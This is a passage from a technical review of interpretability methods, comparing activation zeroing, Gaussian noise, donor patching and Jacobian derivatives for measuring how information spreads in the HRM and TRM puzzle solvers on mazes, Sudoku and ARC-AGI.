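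Probes could predict the opponent's moves, but Cruz also found no significant direct effect from the squares where those moves land, unless another move lands there too. Jenner and colleagues had already suggested one reason, which is that if the network doesn't account for the opponent's best reply, it rates the player's first move no lower than before. The information could therefore be present, and even used, without affecting the measured outcome.

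*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports the same tests on 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer already favours the winning move but the final output is a different one. Patching gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects, and the third move's square still influenced the probability of the winning move. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the network's choice of a different move to a learned preference for safe play, and they recovered 71.7% of these puzzles by pushing the activations against that preference.

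In 63.4% of these puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last attention layer. The final feed-forward layer, which processes each square's row separately, then overturned that ranking. So the information had reached the right squares, and the network discarded it without moving anything further between squares.

All three chess studies measure how much a square affects the chosen move. A locality score measures how a change spreads among the squares, and neither measure can be inferred from the other. Patching a square could alter all 64 rows without changing the move, or alter only two rows and change it. The 1.88 therefore shows that one square matters a great deal to the decision, but not whether its influence stays nearby on the board.

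### Patching HRM's state on Sudoku

Rodrigues and Kang used donor patching to test for content in HRM. For 250 pairs of Sudoku puzzles, they replaced the high-level state (H) in a run on one puzzle with H from the same point in a run on the other. They report that the answer shifted towards the donor puzzle's constraints at every stage they tested, and that HRM even overwrote some of the original puzzle's clues. Replacing the low-level state (L) did not have this effect.

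Without patching, HRM filled in 78.3% of cells correctly. Rodrigues and Kang number its 16 passes from 0 to 15. Patching in a donor H lowered accuracy by 60.6 percentage points at step 4 and 66.7 at step 15, while a donor L lowered it by 2.3 and 0.1. After the H patch at step 4, HRM still had 11 passes left and the original clues available throughout, but it did not recover.

These figures alone can't show transfer. With a donor H at step 15, accuracy on the original puzzle was 78.3 − 66.7 = 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree on about one cell in nine, or 11.1%, so we would expect roughly this accuracy if HRM had switched to the donor's solution, but also if it had filled the grid with random digits. The evidence for a switch comes from the content of the answers, which Rodrigues and Kang illustrate with one pair of puzzles. Counting the cells that match the donor's solution and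 comparing that count with the number expected by chance would make the case much stronger.

If the shift is as general as they describe, H carries information about which puzzle HRM is solving, and HRM uses it. No locality score could support this claim about content. But this intervention, like their others on whole states, changed all 81 cells together, so it does not show whether anything passed from one cell to another.

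A single-cell version would be feasible. The experimenter could start with a Sudoku puzzle that has one solution, but would have exactly two if the clue at cell v were removed. The second solution must have a different digit at v, so changing the clue to that digit gives another puzzle with one solution. The experimenter could run HRM on both puzzles, copy only v's row of H from one run (the donor) to the other, and check the other cells where the two solutions differ. If such a cell changed to the donor's digit, it would have received information about v's digit from v. The experimenter would have to copy the row early in the run, before other cells had taken in the original digit, and might also need to replace the clue in the input, because HRM adds the clues again at every L update.

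## Choosing the disturbance: noise, zero or derivative

An experimenter can obtain a locality score by disturbing the row at the source site. Miyanishi and Morimura add Gaussian noise to the row, drawing a separate random number for each of its 512 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Many other studies replace the activation with zeros, which is called zero ablation. The experimenter can also leave the row undisturbed and use the Jacobian to calculate how the network would respond to an infinitesimal change.

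Miyanishi and Morimura argue against relying on derivatives because they think a disturbance of finite size better reflects the network's causal behaviour when its activations really change. They don't argue against zeroing, and they use it to remove sparse features and to disturb objects in a 3D scene model. The case against zeroing therefore comes largely from other people's work and some simple geometry.

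### Objections to zeroing

Zero has no special status inside a network. Adding 3 to one activation and subtracting it again in the next layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. However, setting that activation to zero now has a different effect, because it corresponds to setting the original activation to −3. Adding noise to the activation has the same effect in both versions of the network.

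Zero may also be a value that the network never produces. According to Rodrigues and Kang, HRM's modules use a normalization step called RMSNorm, which divides a row by the root mean square of its numbers. Leaving aside any learned rescaling, the squares of the 512 numbers then average 1, so the row has a norm of √512, or about 22.6, and cannot be all zeros. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, makes the same point about attention heads in language models. A head's output is never exactly zero during training, so some of the damage from zeroing it may come from using a value the network was not trained on, rather than from losing what the head computed.

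Zeroing also gives the experimenter no control over how far an activation moves. The distance from a row to zero is the row's norm, so a row with a norm of 50 receives ten times the disturbance of a row with a norm of 5. In a network whose rows vary in norm, a map of zeroing effects would partly reflect those norms. This is less of a problem in HRM, where normalization gives every row the same norm. But zeroing then always moves a row by 22.6, whether or not that distance suits the experiment.

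Zeroing also removes too much. We can split any activation into its average over many puzzles and the part specific to the current puzzle. If a number is 5.2 on this puzzle and 5 on average, only the 0.2 distinguishes this puzzle from others. Later layers may still rely on the constant 5, much as they rely on their own fixed weights. Setting the number to zero removes the 5 along with the 0.2, so the resulting damage may have little to do with information about this puzzle.

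Completely zeroing a site gives one measurement, but with noise the experimenter can increase σ and plot the response at each level. This dose-response curve shows whether the effect grows steadily, appears only above some threshold or levels off.

This last objection applies only to complete zeroing, because an experimenter can also shrink an activation part of the way. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, multiplied the outputs of selected attention heads in a small mathematical language model by 0.5 or 1.3. For one group of heads, halving the outputs cut the score on a set of competition problems, AIME 2024, from 13.3% to 3.3%. On another set, MATH, halving raised the score from 56% to 63%, and amplifying raised it to 60%. A single measurement at zero could not have shown that the MATH score rose in both directions. (It may also mean that differences of this size are partly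 chance.)

### What noise and zeroing do to the same row

In HRM, a row of 512 numbers has a norm of 22.6, so zeroing the row moves it a distance of 22.6. Adding noise whose values have an average square of σ² moves the row by about σ√512, which is also about 22.6 when σ = 1.

The two disturbances go in different directions, however. Zeroing moves the row straight back to the origin, while random noise in 512 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given vector. With σ = 1, the noise is about 22.6 units long, but the part of it that lies along the original row is typically only about 1 unit long. By Pythagoras, the noised row has a norm of about √(512 + 512) = 32, and its cosine with the original row is about 22.6/32, or .71. A row of zeros has no direction, so its cosine with the original is undefined.

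With σ = 0.5, the noise has a norm of 11.3 and the noised row has a norm of √(512 + 128) = 25.3, so its cosine with the original row is 22.6/25.3 = .89. For rows of this norm, the cosine is about 1/√(1 + σ²).

| Disturbance | Distance moved | Norm afterwards | Cosine with original row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 11.3 | 25.3 | .89 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 22.6 | 32.0 | .71 |
| Noise, σ = 2 | 45.3 | 50.6 | .45 |
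| Halving the row | 11.3 | 11.3 | 1 |
| Zeroing the row | 22.6 | 0 | undefined |

Noise hides weak signals from later layers but leaves strong ones readable, while zeroing removes both. Suppose a layer recovers some fact by measuring how far the row extends in a particular direction, and on this puzzle the value is 4. After noise with σ = 1, the layer will measure something like 3 or 5, which may well be close enough. After zeroing, it will measure 0. If the original value were only 0.3, the same noise would hide it.

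### The case for zeroing

To test whether a network needs a row, zeroing the row works better than adding noise that leaves most of its direction intact, because zeroing removes all of its content. If the network still gives the right answer, it either didn't need the row on that puzzle or was able to rebuild it. This conclusion is fairly safe, because an unusual value like zero is more likely to cause a failure than to prevent one. A failure is harder to interpret, since it could come from the lost content or from the unusual value.

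Park and colleagues zeroed between five and ten attention heads that had become active during reasoning training. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this lowered the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 26.6% and the AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%. In the same model, zeroing a different group of heads, identified with general-knowledge questions, reduced every score to zero. In a 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the smaller model's scores fell to zero because the general-knowledge heads are indispensable or because zeroing them disrupted the rest of the network.

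Zeroing a random set of components can serve as a control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) zeroed circuits, small sets of components that supposedly carry out a particular task, in five language models. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from zeroing a random set of the same size and mix of component types. For five of the six tasks, zeroing the circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks did clearly more damage, so the number of components zeroed did not fully explain the effect. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, zeroing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as zeroing its own. The average difference was only 0.7 percentage points, which suggests that zeroing had correctly identified important components, but ones that were important for nearly every task.

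Huang used a similar control on GPT-2. He used half of his examples of a copying task to find the five heads whose removal did the most harm, then tested those heads on the other half. Zeroing one of them lowered the correct word's log probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers.

Zeroing is also often defended as simple, but Huang's study shows that this too can be implemented wrongly. GPT-2 mixes the outputs of its heads before an attention block returns its result. Huang found existing code that zeroed a slice of the result after this mixing, which removed part of every head's output. The effects it gave for the 144 heads had a correlation of .057 with the effects of zeroing each head correctly, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

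Zeroing is at least repeatable, whereas the effect of a random disturbance can vary a lot from draw to draw. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared removing a network component with applying random disturbances of equal size. For one component, removal appeared to lower accuracy by 1.65 percentage points more than a single random draw did, but the average difference over ten draws was only 0.32 points.

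Noise is no more natural than zero. In HRM, every row leaves its module with a norm of 22.6, and noise with σ = 1 raises the norm to 32, which the module also can't produce. Noise also adds content. The new row may partly resemble the row for a different digit or a wall, and later layers will respond to that. Gaussian noise also has the same scale for all 512 numbers in the row, although some may vary widely from puzzle to puzzle and others hardly at all. A disturbance of 1 is within the normal range for a number that usually varies by 5, but far outside it for one that varies by 0.01.

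Picozzi (2026) describes a related problem in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. One can generally stretch or squeeze a network's activations and have the next layer undo the change. This changes all the distances between activations but leaves the network's behaviour the same. Noise with a given σ would then disturb the network differently, and the norms in a locality score would also change. So noise avoids the problem that shifting an activation creates for zeroing, but it is still affected by stretching.

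### When zero and other replacements agree

Sometimes the choice of replacement makes little difference. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five language models of about a billion parameters each by setting between 25% and 100% of the numbers in a weight matrix to zero. They then compared the models' errors with those of people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They report qualitatively similar results when they used the average weight instead of zero.

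This is reassuring for that study, but it provides little evidence about activations. Weights in a trained matrix usually average close to zero, so replacing them with their average is nearly the same as zeroing them, whereas activations can have averages far from zero. Roll and colleagues also accept that such damage can put a network into states unlike those that occurred in training, and they describe their experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of what each part normally does. The agreement that Li and Subramani report is more relevant because they replaced activations. Their conclusions held when they used averages instead of zeros.

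We can work out when the two should agree. Call the average activation μ, and let V be the average squared distance between an activation and μ. The average squared distance that each replacement moves an activation is then:

Replacement with zero: ‖μ‖² + V

Replacement with the mean: V

Replacement with the activation from another input, drawn at random: 2V

Zeroing and mean replacement agree when the average is close to zero. Otherwise zeroing moves the activation further, and the extra distance comes entirely from removing the average. Drawing a replacement from another input (resampling) always moves the activation √2 times as far as mean replacement, since the two activations both deviate from the average. For rows with a norm of 22.6, the distances depend on how much of the squared norm belongs to the average:

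| Share of squared norm in the average | Zero | Mean | Resampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.6 | 22.6 | 32.0 |
| Half | 22.6 | 16.0 | 22.6 |
| Three quarters | 22.6 | 11.3 | 16.0 |

Mean replacement removes only the part of an activation specific to the input, which answers the objection about removing too much, but the result may not be a realistic activation. If half the cells in a maze are walls and half are open, the average row lies between the two, and no real cell may have a row like it. The experimenter also has to decide what to average over. Kousar and Zia averaged over 256 images and all positions within them, which erases differences between positions as well as between images.

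Resampling uses an activation that the network produced, so each row is realistic on its own. But the activation contains content from a different input, which may conflict with the rest of the network. Kousar and Zia found that resampling did significantly more damage than mean replacement for seven of the twelve components tested in one network, and significantly less for none. This fits the larger distance, although the conflicting content may also have contributed. The two methods ranked the components in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of .96.

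An experimenter can also search for an optimal replacement, the constant that does the least damage on average. Neither zero nor the mean can do less, so any damage that remains can't come from a badly chosen constant. This makes the optimal constant attractive for testing necessity. It is less suitable for testing locality, because the search requires a measure of damage to minimize, and because a replacement chosen to disturb the network as little as possible is an odd way to measure how far a disturbance spreads.

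### HRM on mazes: zeroing and donor patching disagree

The choice of replacement changes the conclusion in the very network that Miyanishi and Morimura studied. Besides donor patching, Rodrigues and Kang ran ablation experiments on HRM's H and L. Their appendix confirms that these set the whole state to zero, either in all 16 passes or in a single one. The table shows how much the share of valid routes fell, in percentage points, from 93.5% for the zeroing experiments and 92.0% for donor patching:

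| Intervention on mazes | Loss when applied to H | Loss when applied to L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero in all passes | 32.5 | 8.5 |
| Zero in the last pass only | 38.5 | at most 4.5 |
| Donor state at step 4 | 0.8 | 43.2 |
| Donor state at the last step | 26 | between 43 and 56 |

Going by the zeroing results, H matters far more than L. Donor patching points to L instead.

The size of the disturbance can't explain this reversal. A donor row is at most about √2 times as far from the original row as zero is, unless the two rows tend to point in opposite directions. That could make donor patching somewhat more disruptive than zeroing in general, but for H it was less disruptive.

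A better explanation is that HRM can rebuild L but doesn't correct it. Every update of L adds in H and the maze itself, so when L is set to zero, the network can work out the route again and largely recover. A donor L already contains a route for the wrong maze, and the network continues from that route. On this reading the two experiments don't contradict each other, but zeroing L alone would not have shown that HRM uses the route stored there.

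Zeroing and the donor experiments also gave different results on Sudoku. In the donor experiments, only a foreign H did much damage, but zeroing either H or L in all passes lowered cell accuracy by 19.3 points, which suggests that they matter equally.

Zeroing H in only the last pass did more damage than zeroing it in every pass (38.5 against 32.5 points on mazes, and 26.0 against 19.3 on Sudoku). If the damage came only from lost content, removing more content should not reduce it. When H is zero from the beginning, L develops without it. When H is zeroed only in the last pass, L has developed alongside a complete H, and the resulting combination of a mature L and an empty H did not occur in training. This would fit the objection that zeroing creates unfamiliar states, but Rodrigues and Kang did not test it, and L may simply have taken over more of the computation in the runs without H.

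### How much damage comes from size and place

An intervention can do damage for reasons unrelated to the content it removes. Any disturbance of the same size at the same place in the network might do as much damage. Kousar and Zia tested this possibility with what they call a size-matched null.

Kousar and Zia studied MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and keep a row of numbers for each patch. Components called mixers pass information between patches. Some mixers are attention layers and others are Mamba layers, which scan the patches in sequence. Kousar and Zia removed a mixer by replacing its output x with its average x̄ rather than zero, which adds x̄ − x to the network's running total. For the null, they added the same numbers in a scrambled order. The scrambled disturbance has the same norm and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to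 what the mixer computed. If removal does more damage than the null, the excess must come from the lost content.

In the smallest MambaVision model, tested on 50,000 images, removing a single mixer lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the scrambled disturbances lowered it by almost the same amount. The average difference was 0.016 points, with a 90% interval from 0.044 points in one direction to 0.016 in the other. Where the disturbance occurred mattered much more. Removing one mixer lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while removing another, which caused a disturbance of about the same relative size, lowered it by 0.08 points.

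The method can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small and Swin-T, two image classifiers that use only attention, removing a layer was up to 4.2 and 1.0 points worse than the null, respectively. But removal also did more damage overall in these networks, 2.10 and 1.66 points on average, which leaves more room for a difference. Kousar and Zia therefore calculated a content share, which is 0 if the null reproduces the damage for every component and 1 if the differences are as large as the damage. It was .91 for DeiT-Small, .24 for Swin-T and between .20 and .42 for the three MambaVision models. How much of the damage follows from size and place thus depends heavily on the network, and one can't assume either answer without running the control.

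The result also depends on how much the experimenter removes. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention mixers from the smallest MambaVision model together, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, almost seven times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Scrambled disturbances of all six, arranged to reinforce each other as the real removals did, lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Each mixer's content had seemed unimportant only because the others could make up for its loss.

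Scrambling can do more damage than the real removal because it can move large values into positions that normally hold small ones. This happened in the first layer of DeiT-Small, where scrambling caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real removal only 1.4. Gaussian noise could have the same problem, since it puts equally large random numbers everywhere. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second null, which flips the signs of about half the numbers and leaves their sizes in place. In MambaVision, it gave nearly the same result as scrambling.

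Rodrigues and Kang compared their zeroed runs with undisturbed runs, not with a size-matched null, so we don't know how much of the 32.5-point loss on mazes any equally large disturbance of H would have caused. Adding noise with σ = 1 at the same site would be an easy control. For a row with a norm of 22.6, this noise changes the row by as much as zeroing does but is unrelated to the row's content, so it is very nearly a size-matched null. Comparing the two would separate the effect of losing the content from the effect of being disturbed.

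### Finite noise and derivatives

Derivatives are closely related to weak noise. If the noise is weak enough, the network responds in proportion to it, and the change at site u is the Jacobian block for u and the source site v, multiplied by the noise. Over many random draws, the root-mean-square size of this change is

σK[u, v]

where K[u, v] is the strength of influence that Miyanishi and Morimura calculate from the Jacobian. Doubling σ doubles the change at every site, so σ cancels out of the locality score. In this range the score doesn't depend on the strength of the noise, and derivatives give the same picture without any random draws. The choice between them matters only when the network's response stops being proportional.

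Attention can easily produce such a response. If a row attends to only two sites, v and w, then v's share is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the amount by which v's attention score exceeds w's. When s is 8, v's share is .9997 and its derivative with respect to s is about .0003. According to the derivative, lowering s by 10 should reduce the share by about .003, but the share falls to .12, so the derivative underestimates the change by a factor of more than 250. When s is 0, the derivative is .25, so raising s by 10 should increase the share by 2.5. That is impossible because the share can't exceed 1, and the true increase is .5.

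Derivatives can miss an influence that appears only when attention shifts to another site, or exaggerate one that soon levels off as the disturbance grows. These errors vary from site to site, so dividing by the total change doesn't cancel them. A map based on derivatives could therefore overstate or understate how local the network is under real disturbances.

How serious this is in practice depends on the size of the disturbance, and Picozzi's results show that derivatives can be very accurate for small ones. He changed activations in 11 language models at three depths and predicted the effect on the next word's probabilities. The measure of change was the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The prediction was

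KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ

where δ is the change to the activation and G is a matrix calculated from derivatives of the undisturbed network. The formula is quadratic because the divergence is at its minimum, 0, when nothing has changed, and any smooth function is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Over 99 measurements, the ratio of the actual to the predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

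This is good evidence against dismissing derivatives altogether. But Picozzi chose small steps for this comparison, and the prediction concerns the network's output as a whole, while a locality score depends on how the change divides among sites. Noise strong enough to often make a cell's answer wrong may be well outside the range where such predictions hold. The two methods disagree for HRM on Sudoku, where the derivatives show a preference for cells in the same column that noise doesn't reproduce.

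A dose-response curve would show whether derivatives are enough for a particular network. If the locality score stays the same as σ rises from 0.01 to the strength used in the experiment, derivatives would have been enough. If the score changes, the value of σ at which it starts to change is the limit up to which derivatives can be trusted. Miyanishi and Morimura report their scores at calibrated strengths and don't give such a curve.

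### Calibrating the noise

Researchers must also justify their choice of σ. Miyanishi and Morimura choose it using two rules that don't depend on the locality score, so they can't tune the noise to produce a score they like.

On mazes and Sudoku, they aim for noise that causes a self-drop of roughly 30%. The self-drop is the loss of accuracy in the network's prediction at the site they disturb. On ARC-AGI, they set the signal-to-noise ratio to 1, which makes the noise as strong as the activation. For a row with a norm of 22.6, this corresponds to σ = 1 and a cosine of .71.

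The self-drop also guards against a misleading result that Miyanishi and Morimura call dilution. To measure how an effect decays with distance, they divide the loss of accuracy caused by disturbing distant sites by the self-drop. Suppose that disturbing a cell lowers its own accuracy by 30 points, and disturbing a distant cell lowers it by 1.5. The distant effect is then 5% of the self-drop, which indicates a local influence. If the noise is so weak that the self-drop is only 2 points, the same 1.5 points come to 75%. The influence then seems hardly to decay, even though the disturbance has barely affected anything and the 1.5 points may be due to chance. They therefore treat a channel as unreliable if its self-drop is below 10%.

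This threshold is a sensible precaution, but it applies to predictions, while the locality score measures activations. L affects the answer only through H, so noise could change many rows of L substantially and still produce a small self-drop. Rodrigues and Kang found that even zeroing all of L in a single pass lowered Sudoku accuracy by no more than 1 point, which suggests a 30% self-drop may be hard to reach by disturbing one row of L. A low self-drop in an L channel is a reason for caution about its effect on answers, but it doesn't prove the noise was too weak to show where activations change.

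Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Huang notes that a network can become much less confident without changing its answer, and that the accuracy of a network that is always wrong can't fall any further. In his experiments, the probability of the correct answer still changed in both situations. A calibration based on probabilities would detect noise that makes the correct digit less likely without changing the network's answer.

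Calibrating the noise by different rules limits what we can conclude from comparing tasks. A target for the self-drop fixes the effect of the noise and lets its strength vary. One network might reach a 30% self-drop with σ = 0.4, where the noised row keeps a cosine of .93 with the original, and another only with σ = 2, where the cosine is .45. A signal-to-noise ratio of 1 instead fixes the strength, so the self-drop could be 5% in one network and 80% in another. If the locality score varies with σ, part of any difference between ARC-AGI and the other two tasks may come from the calibration, in addition to the differences in region size that the geometry-matched baseline is meant to reveal.

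Mazes and Sudoku use the same rule for setting the noise, but comparing results between them is still a problem. Making 30% of predictions fail may take much less noise when a cell could hold any of nine digits than when it is either on the route or off it. Comparing H and L within one task is safer, as long as the noise affects both similarly. Miyanishi and Morimura plot each channel's self-drop for mazes and Sudoku, so readers can check how similar the effects are.

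## What the test found in two recursive puzzle solvers

Miyanishi and Morimura ran the noise test on both HRM and TRM, using mazes, Sudoku and ARC-AGI as tasks. They used public checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) and trained no networks themselves for the main experiments. They report 50 examples for each combination of network and task in the text, but their results table lists 50 for mazes and 30 for the other two tasks. For ARC-AGI, they kept only examples with 2 to 15 objects.

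### Choosing a moment in the run

To choose where in the run to add the noise, Miyanishi and Morimura measured how much H and L changed from pass to pass. The change dropped sharply after the first pass on mazes, declined over several passes on Sudoku, and showed no clear drop on ARC-AGI. The answers they decoded after the first pass already had much of the final structure. They therefore measured locality in the first pass, around the last L update of its last cycle.

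Adding noise in the first pass suits mazes better than Sudoku. Ren and Liu found that HRM's error on an individual Sudoku puzzle can drop suddenly, while the average over many puzzles falls smoothly. Averages can therefore suggest steady refinement from the first pass onwards even if HRM solves a particular puzzle all at once in its ninth. Ren and Liu also found that HRM sometimes keeps a wrong answer for many passes. Noise in the first pass shows how a change spreads while HRM forms its first answer, but the spread could be quite different in the pass where HRM leaves a wrong answer for the right one.

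### Noise in H stays closer to its source

The table gives the within-H scores, for which Miyanishi and Morimura disturbed the high-level state and read that same state. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Network | Task | Examples | Baseline | Within-H score (95% interval) | Multiple of baseline | Extra share at source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | Maze | 50 | .026 | .373 (.361–.384) | 14.3 | .36 |
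| HRM | Sudoku | 30 | .111 | .374 (.370–.377) | 3.4 | .30 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | 30 | .384 | .619 (.564–.677) | 1.6 | .38 |
| TRM | Maze | 50 | .026 | .580 (.567–.594) | 22.3 | .57 |
| TRM | Sudoku | 30 | .111 | .193 (.190–.196) | 1.7 | .09 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | 30 | .314 | .754 (.697–.805) | 2.4 | .64 |

All six scores are clearly above their baselines. Miyanishi and Morimura also report that the within-H score was at least as high as the within-L score in all six cases. If H and L were equally likely to score higher in each case, and the cases were independent, H would score higher in all six about once in 64 tries. The cases aren't fully independent, since the same two designs and three kinds of region recur, so the evidence that H is more local is suggestive but not overwhelming.

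The gap between H and L varies widely. It is clearest for TRM on mazes, where H scored .580 and L scored .032. The baseline is .026, so after noise was added to one row of L, the source cell and its two neighbours received hardly more of the change than any three cells on the route would. For HRM on Sudoku, H scored .374 and L scored .371 (.368–.374). The intervals overlap, and a difference of .003 would not matter in practice even if it were real. The safest general statement is that H was not less local than L.

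That still counts against the claim that H is global, if "global" means that noise in H spreads more widely than noise in L. It fits better with Jolicoeur-Martineau's view of H as a draft of the answer.

However, the scores don't show that H passes information to neighbouring cells. Suppose an extra share e of the change stays at the source site, and the rest spreads evenly over all the valid sites. With a baseline of b, the score would then be

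Loc = e + (1 − e)b

Solving for e gives the last column of the table. HRM's scores range from .373 to .619, or from 1.6 to 14.3 times the baseline, but its values of e vary less, at .36, .30 and .38. A network that kept roughly a third of every disturbance in place and scattered the rest regardless of walls, boxes or objects would produce all three scores.

This doesn't prove that HRM works this way, since different mixtures of retention and local transport can give the same score. On mazes, HRM's within-H heatmap is strongly concentrated at the source cells, which suggests that retention accounts for a good part of the score.

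The maze scores are also limited because they count only cells on the route and ignore the other 785 or so. A change that leaked into dead ends would not lower the scores, although a network that has to find the route must also rule out the dead ends. For example, if about 57% of TRM's change on the route stayed at the source cell and the rest spread evenly over the other route cells, and each off-route cell changed as much as a distant route cell, the source cell's share of the change over the whole maze would be only about 15%.

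### From one cycle to the next

Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that H and L do not have fixed local and global roles. On their reading, an H update places information at or near the cell that it concerns, and repeated cycles then carry these local pieces further and build them up into wider structure, such as a route. The evidence for the second half comes from the cross-HH channel, for which they disturbed H in one cycle and read it in the next. For TRM, the scores were:

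| Task | Baseline | Within-H | Cross-HH (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | .026 | .580 | .039 (.038–.040) |
| Sudoku | .111 | .193 | .210 (.203–.218) |
| ARC-AGI | .314 | .754 | .434 (.363–.506) |

On mazes, a change that was mostly local within a cycle had spread over nearly the whole route by the next cycle. On ARC-AGI, much of the locality was lost by the next cycle, though the locality score stayed above its baseline. Both results fit the reading. On Sudoku, the score was slightly higher in the next cycle than within a cycle, and the intervals don't overlap, so by this measure the change did not spread any further.

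The maze result probably reflects L more than H. Between one H update and the next, TRM performs four L updates on a maze, and each adds H to L and the puzzle. Noise in H therefore enters L, where a change spreads almost evenly along the route, as the within-L score of .032 shows. The next H update adds L back in. This would be enough to bring the cross-HH score close to the baseline, even if H itself carried no information between cells.

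The number of updates also affects how local a channel looks. If the within-H channel covers a single H update, the noise passes through one call to TRM's two-layer network before the reading, while a full cycle on a maze has five calls, or ten layers. Almost any network that mixes rows would look less local after ten layers than after two. The fall from .580 to .039 is good evidence that the change spreads within a cycle, but it could happen without a special mechanism that first stores local summaries and then distributes them. The same caution applies to comparisons of H with L.

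For HRM on mazes, Miyanishi and Morimura also measured the loss of accuracy at increasing distances, as a fraction of the self-drop. The effect of noise that H carried across cycles fell off more slowly with distance than the effect of noise within a cycle. This result agrees with the TRM findings and is based on the effect on the answer rather than on how much the activations changed.

If the noise is too weak, dilution could distort this evidence. Miyanishi and Morimura describe direct noise in H as reliable for HRM on mazes. The clearest failures are on Sudoku, where they call several of TRM's cross channels broad or "noise-ceiling cases". They don't define "noise-ceiling", but it presumably means that the noise could not produce the intended self-drop. They chart the self-drops with a line at the 10% threshold, but they don't list the channels below it, and the charts don't cover ARC-AGI.

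The rise from .193 to .210 on Sudoku may therefore come from an unreliable channel, so it isn't a good reason to reject the idea that cycles spread information. The TRM results on Sudoku don't provide good evidence for that idea either.

### Derivatives rank H and L differently

Miyanishi and Morimura also calculated a locality score from the Jacobian. They used 191 mazes for HRM, 530 for TRM and 100 examples for each of the other combinations. For each site u, they took the strength of its influence on itself and divided it by the total influence that it receives from all P sites, then averaged the results:

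ℓ = (1/P) Σ_u ( K[u, u] / Σ_v K[u, v] )

They write K_L when the output is a row of L and K_H when it is a row of H.

| Network | Task | Score for K_L | Score for K_H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRM | Maze | .331 | .225 |
| HRM | Sudoku | .289 | .205 |
| HRM | ARC-AGI | .541 | .537 |
| TRM | Maze | .576 | .701 |
| TRM | Sudoku | .372 | .368 |
| TRM | ARC-AGI | .632 | .681 |

In HRM on mazes and Sudoku, L is clearly more local than H when measured with derivatives, but H is at least as local as L when measured with noise. In TRM on mazes and ARC-AGI, H is more local than L by both methods.

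The two scores differ in the region they count as well as in the size of the disturbance, so either difference could help explain HRM's reversal. The derivative score counts only the site itself, while the noise score for mazes also includes the cells one step away. Suppose that in L, .33 of a change stays at the source cell and .02 reaches its neighbours, while in H, .22 stays and .16 reaches them. The derivative score would rank L first, .33 to .22, the noise score would rank H first, .38 to .35, and both rankings would be correct.

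The two methods may also start from different states. K_H specifies that the output is in H, but not whether the source is in H or L. A separate table gives derivatives from H to H across successive updates. For HRM on mazes, the share of influence from the same site was .900 for the first pair of H updates and .462 for the next. Both are far above the .225 for K_H, so K_H probably does not measure the same path as the within-H noise.

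These H-to-H figures give some independent support for the idea that H's influence widens over time. The same-site share also fell from .480 to .218 for HRM on Sudoku, and from .736 to .650, .517 and then .507 on ARC-AGI. The comparable L-to-L derivatives show no such decline within the cycles that Miyanishi and Morimura examined. On mazes, the share was .263 for two L updates in the first cycle, .261 for the step that crosses an H update, and .260 for two L updates in the second cycle. Influence on L hardly changed when an H update came in between, though one would expect it to become noticeably wider if HRM's H module broadcast a global plan to every cell.

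One disagreement is too large for the difference in regions to explain. For TRM on mazes, K_L gives a same-site share of .576, while the within-L score under noise was .032. The within-L region includes the source site, so the average source share under noise was at most .032.

Very weak noise can't explain the gap either, because its effects follow the derivatives. Strong noise could, if it pushed TRM out of the range where its response is proportional to the noise. K_L may also cover fewer updates than the within-L channel, or it may start from H. The two scores also divide by different totals, which could matter a lot if a few cells reacted strongly to noise anywhere on the route, although Miyanishi and Morimura describe the within-L heatmap as broadly distributed. A run with very weak noise in the same channel would help to separate these explanations. If the score rose from .032 towards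 .576, the strength of the noise would be responsible.

The averages also hide large differences between cells. In a TRM maze that Miyanishi and Morimura selected for its high variance, influence was mostly local along some stretches of corridor but came from far away for certain cells near junctions and bottlenecks. In a Sudoku puzzle selected in the same way, more heavily constrained cells had lower locality. Because these are single examples chosen for high variance, they show that such patterns occur but not how common they are. They also suggest why an average near .5 need not describe a typical cell.

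### Boxes, rows and columns in Sudoku

Miyanishi and Morimura break Sudoku down by box, row and column, which allows a more precise comparison. The breakdown covers all 6,480 ordered pairs of different cells, and the shares expected by chance are .10 for the box and .075 each for the row and the column.

Measured with derivatives, about a quarter of the influence on L in HRM comes from cells in the same column, more than three times the share expected by chance. Noise and a third method, which sets individual sparse features to zero, gave shares close to chance for every group in both networks.

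The preference for columns does not clearly show that HRM has learned the rules. Sudoku's rules treat rows and columns alike, so a network that followed them should depend similarly on both. The preference may partly reflect the order of the cells in the array, where cells in the same column are always a multiple of nine positions apart.

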